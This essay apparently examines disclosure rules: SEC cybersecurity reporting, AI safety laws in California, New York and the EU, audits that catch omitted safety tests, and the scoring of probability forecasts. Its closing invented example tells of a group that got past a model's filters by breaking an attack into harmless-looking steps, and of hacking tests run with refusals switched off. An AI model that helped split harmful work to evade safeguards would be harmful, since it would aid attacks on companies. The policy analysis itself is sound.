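In 2023 the SEC adopted rules specifying what companies must disclose about cybersecurity. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages serious cyber risks, how its board oversees them, and which managers are responsible. A companion rule requires the company to file a Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events, within four business days of deciding that an attack is material.

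Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), examined the new annual sections of 3,440 companies. The sections averaged 739 words, and a language model could summarize them in about 40 percent of their length. Specific terms made up about 5 percent of the text, roughly the same share that Hope and colleagues found in ordinary risk factors.

The rule produced new information. The median company kept its roughly 25 sentences about cybersecurity in the risk factors and added 29 in the new section. About three-quarters of the sentences in the risk factors described possible harm, while most of those in the new section described procedures and the people who oversee them.

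However, companies that had suffered attacks or had serious weaknesses in their computer controls did not write longer or more specific sections than other companies. Each company's text was similar in length and specificity to that of its closest peers. A reader therefore could not have used the amount of detail to tell which companies had been attacked or had weak controls. Breached companies may still have written different things in equally specific words, which these measures would miss.

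Haapamäki and Sihvonen then studied 1,204 annual reports that companies had filed well apart from their earnings announcements. They found no clear relationship between the length, specificity or padding of the new section and share price movements or trading volume. However, their study could easily have missed a small price effect like the one Hope and colleagues found in a sample about 12 times as large.

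AT&T's 2024 filings show what the annual sections leave out. In February, the company warned that cyberattacks "may have a material adverse effect" and described its audit committee and security office. In July, it reported on Form 8-K that, between April 14 and April 25, intruders had copied records of customers' calls and texts. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite earlier research showing that markets typically react badly to such announcements.

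The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation wants the SEC to replace the annual requirements with a more flexible standard and drop the four-day deadline. It argues that the annual section may change how companies behave more than it informs investors, and that early reports can distract managers during an attack and alert other intruders. The study offers some support for the complaint about the annual section. The danger of early reports is a reason to let companies withhold technical details or, in some cases, wait until they have stopped the attack, but it is a poor reason to drop the requirement that they tell investors what happened.

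### What AI laws make developers publish

AI laws also require accounts of both procedures and events, but developers often send the accounts of events only to the government.

| Rule | What the public gets | What goes to the government |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, reasons for changing it, and a report on each new model | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
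| The EU's code of practice | Summaries of the framework and of reports on models, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and reports, and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports on new models, much as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses the complaint that developers quietly rewrite their commitments. A large developer must follow its published framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This should help readers who currently can't tell whether a developer withheld something to stop attackers or to protect its business.

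The main weakness of SB 53 is that developers still write their own thresholds, so they can comply with their frameworks by making them too vague to violate.

Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must produce a yearly summary of AI incidents that does not name the developers. Readers could use it to revise their estimate of how often incidents occur, but not to learn which developer has the most. They could learn both from a report that named the developers and omitted dangerous technical details.

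Developers who sign the EU code have to give much more evidence to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. In the full report on a model, they must explain why they consider the risk acceptable and include samples of what the model wrote in tests. There are good reasons to keep parts of this report from the public, but outsiders can't tell whether the published summary is fair. The AI Office could help by stating whether the summary leaves out any result that would change its conclusion.

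New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large AI developers and report on them every year. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for such companies, so the law may improve the documents mainly because the office will read them regularly and can ask questions about them.

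### Checking for tests that developers leave out

Publication rules alone don't reveal bad results that a developer has omitted. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 could uncover these omissions if auditors see a complete record of the tests.

Suppose again that a developer ran 40 safety tests and hid three failures. An auditor who picks 10 of the 40 at random and looks for them in the system card has about a 59 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Picking 20 raises the chance to about 88 percent. But if the developer also leaves the three failures off the list of tests it gives the auditor, the chance is zero. The auditor would therefore need to check the list against something harder to edit, such as records of computing use.

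The main objection to audits is that they can give false comfort. At the lowest audit level Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An audit requirement would be more useful if the public version of the audit report had to state what the auditor examined and what the company refused to show.

Readers also can't interpret the results that developers do publish, and a reporting template is meant to fix this. STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they graded the answers, how they got the model to perform at its best, and how people or other models did on the same test.

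Anthropic tested how well people could plan for a biological weapon with Claude Opus 4. A reader who wants to apply the scores to real attackers also needs to know how many people took part, what training they had and how long they worked.

STREAM could make tests easier to compare, but a developer that ran 40 tests could complete the template for 37 and hide the other three. Developers also need to be able to withhold answers that could help attackers. The template and the audit would work better together than separately.

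### Marking what changed

Cohen and colleagues found that investors were slow to react when companies changed the wording of their filings, even though anyone could compare the old and new versions. A rule could require companies and developers to mark additions and deletions in each new edition.

Software can already mark the changes between two versions of a document, so the marks alone would add little for a reader with good tools. The reason for each change would add more, because only the writer knows it. A short label could show whether the change came from a new event, a new estimate or just new wording. When Google DeepMind made its threshold for faster AI research vaguer, such a label would have shown readers whether the company had changed its view of the danger.

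Explaining deletions might also make lawyers less afraid to make them. If the furniture maker writes that it removed the earthquake paragraph because it closed its warehouse in the earthquake zone, it will have a good answer when shareholders ask why.

Companies could label each change to their risk disclosures by type. These labels would be factual statements, so a company would take a risk by calling a change "new wording" when it knew that a warning had come true. That risk might deter cautious lawyers from using the label for every change. Of the less tried ideas, labelling would cost the least, and companies could start without building anything new.

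### Publishing a range of probabilities

A developer could replace a rating such as "low" with a best estimate and a range for the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. Developers who sign the EU code already have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the result in words.

A wide range shows readers how uncertain the developer is, which a word like "plausible" doesn't do. Ranges therefore address the strongest reason not to publish numbers, which is that they may seem more certain than they are. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage and has a yearly probability between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The expected loss is between $10 million and $50 million a year, which an insurer can use as a starting point.

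A developer could make its range so wide that nothing would contradict it. Asking for a best estimate as well would reduce this problem, but the developer would have little reason to choose the number carefully unless someone were going to compare it with what later happened.

Companies would also worry about lawsuits if they published a low estimate and the event then happened. In an annual report, the safe harbor for forecasts would probably protect an honest estimate with adequate warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a rule requiring estimates in Form S-1 would need its own protection for estimates made honestly and on a reasonable basis.

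### Scoring past warnings

Once warnings have probabilities, researchers can score them. A common method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose two companies each warned of 20 events, and four of each company's events happened within the year. Company A copied an industry average and gave every event a 20 percent chance. Company B gave five events a 60 percent chance, and three of them happened. It gave the other 15 a 5 percent chance, and one of those happened.

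| | Events it expected | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Company B | 3.75 | 4 | 0.11 |

Company A predicted the exact total but didn't tell readers which events to expect. Company B scored better because it knew its own risks. Scoring therefore discourages the copying that makes many risk factors useless. However, researchers would need several years of forecasts to tell whether a good score came from knowledge or luck.

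The method can't settle disputes about the worst AI risks. If ten developers each have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them will cause one in a decade. If each developer's yearly chance is 0.05 percent, that figure rises to 95 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore only modestly favor the lower estimate of yearly risk.

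Developers can instead be scored on forecasts of smaller events, such as whether outsiders will find a way around a new model's safeguards within six months, or whether a model will break into a real system during a test. Anthropic could have given a probability that it would meet its threshold for accelerated research by a certain date, instead of writing that it "may imminently" do so.

A good warning can also prevent the event it describes, for example by leading the company to replace its billing system. The warning will then look like a false alarm, so readers should consider what the company did about a warning as well as the warning's score. Companies might also choose events that are easy to predict, so an outside body should define the events. With those precautions, scoring is worth trying first on common events such as data breaches.

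### A generic warning, rewritten

A developer might publish this sentence today: "Our models may be misused for cyberattacks, which could cause serious harm and damage our reputation." Calder AI, an invented company, could replace it with the following entry, whose facts are also invented.

> Misuse for hacking is the most serious of our current risks, because it has already happened and our newest model is better at it. Between February and May 2026, one group used Calder 4 to attack 12 companies and broke into two. The group got past our filters by dividing its work into steps that looked harmless. We closed its accounts on May 9. In August we gave Calder 5 all 40 tasks in our hacking test, with its refusals switched off and ten attempts at each task. It completed 22 tasks at least once, compared with 13 for Calder 4 under the same conditions and 25 for a professional tester who had eight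 hours for each task. With our normal safeguards on, Calder 5 completed three. We will not release a model that completes more than five with those safeguards on. We estimate an 8 percent chance (range 4 to 15 percent) that someone will use our models to cause more than $10 million of damage in a single attack during 2027. Our estimate for 2026 was 3 percent, and we know of no such attack so far. Since March we have added the attacks to this disclosure, raised our estimate because of them and the August results, and deleted a statement, no longer true, that we knew of no successful misuse. We have left out how the group divided its work because others could copy the method. Our outside reviewer saw those details and checked our list of tests against our computing records. She found no missing tests but thinks the top of our range should be 25 percent.

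A competitor could not truthfully copy this entry, and later events could prove much of it wrong. The entry is about 280 words long, so fifty like it would come to about 14,000 words, a fifth of the length of Anthropic's risk section.

Calder's lawyers would probably object most to the forecast and the reviewer's disagreement. California, New York and the EU do not require developers to publish numerical forecasts, so a company that published one would take on the legal risk while its competitors continued to write only that something "may" happen.
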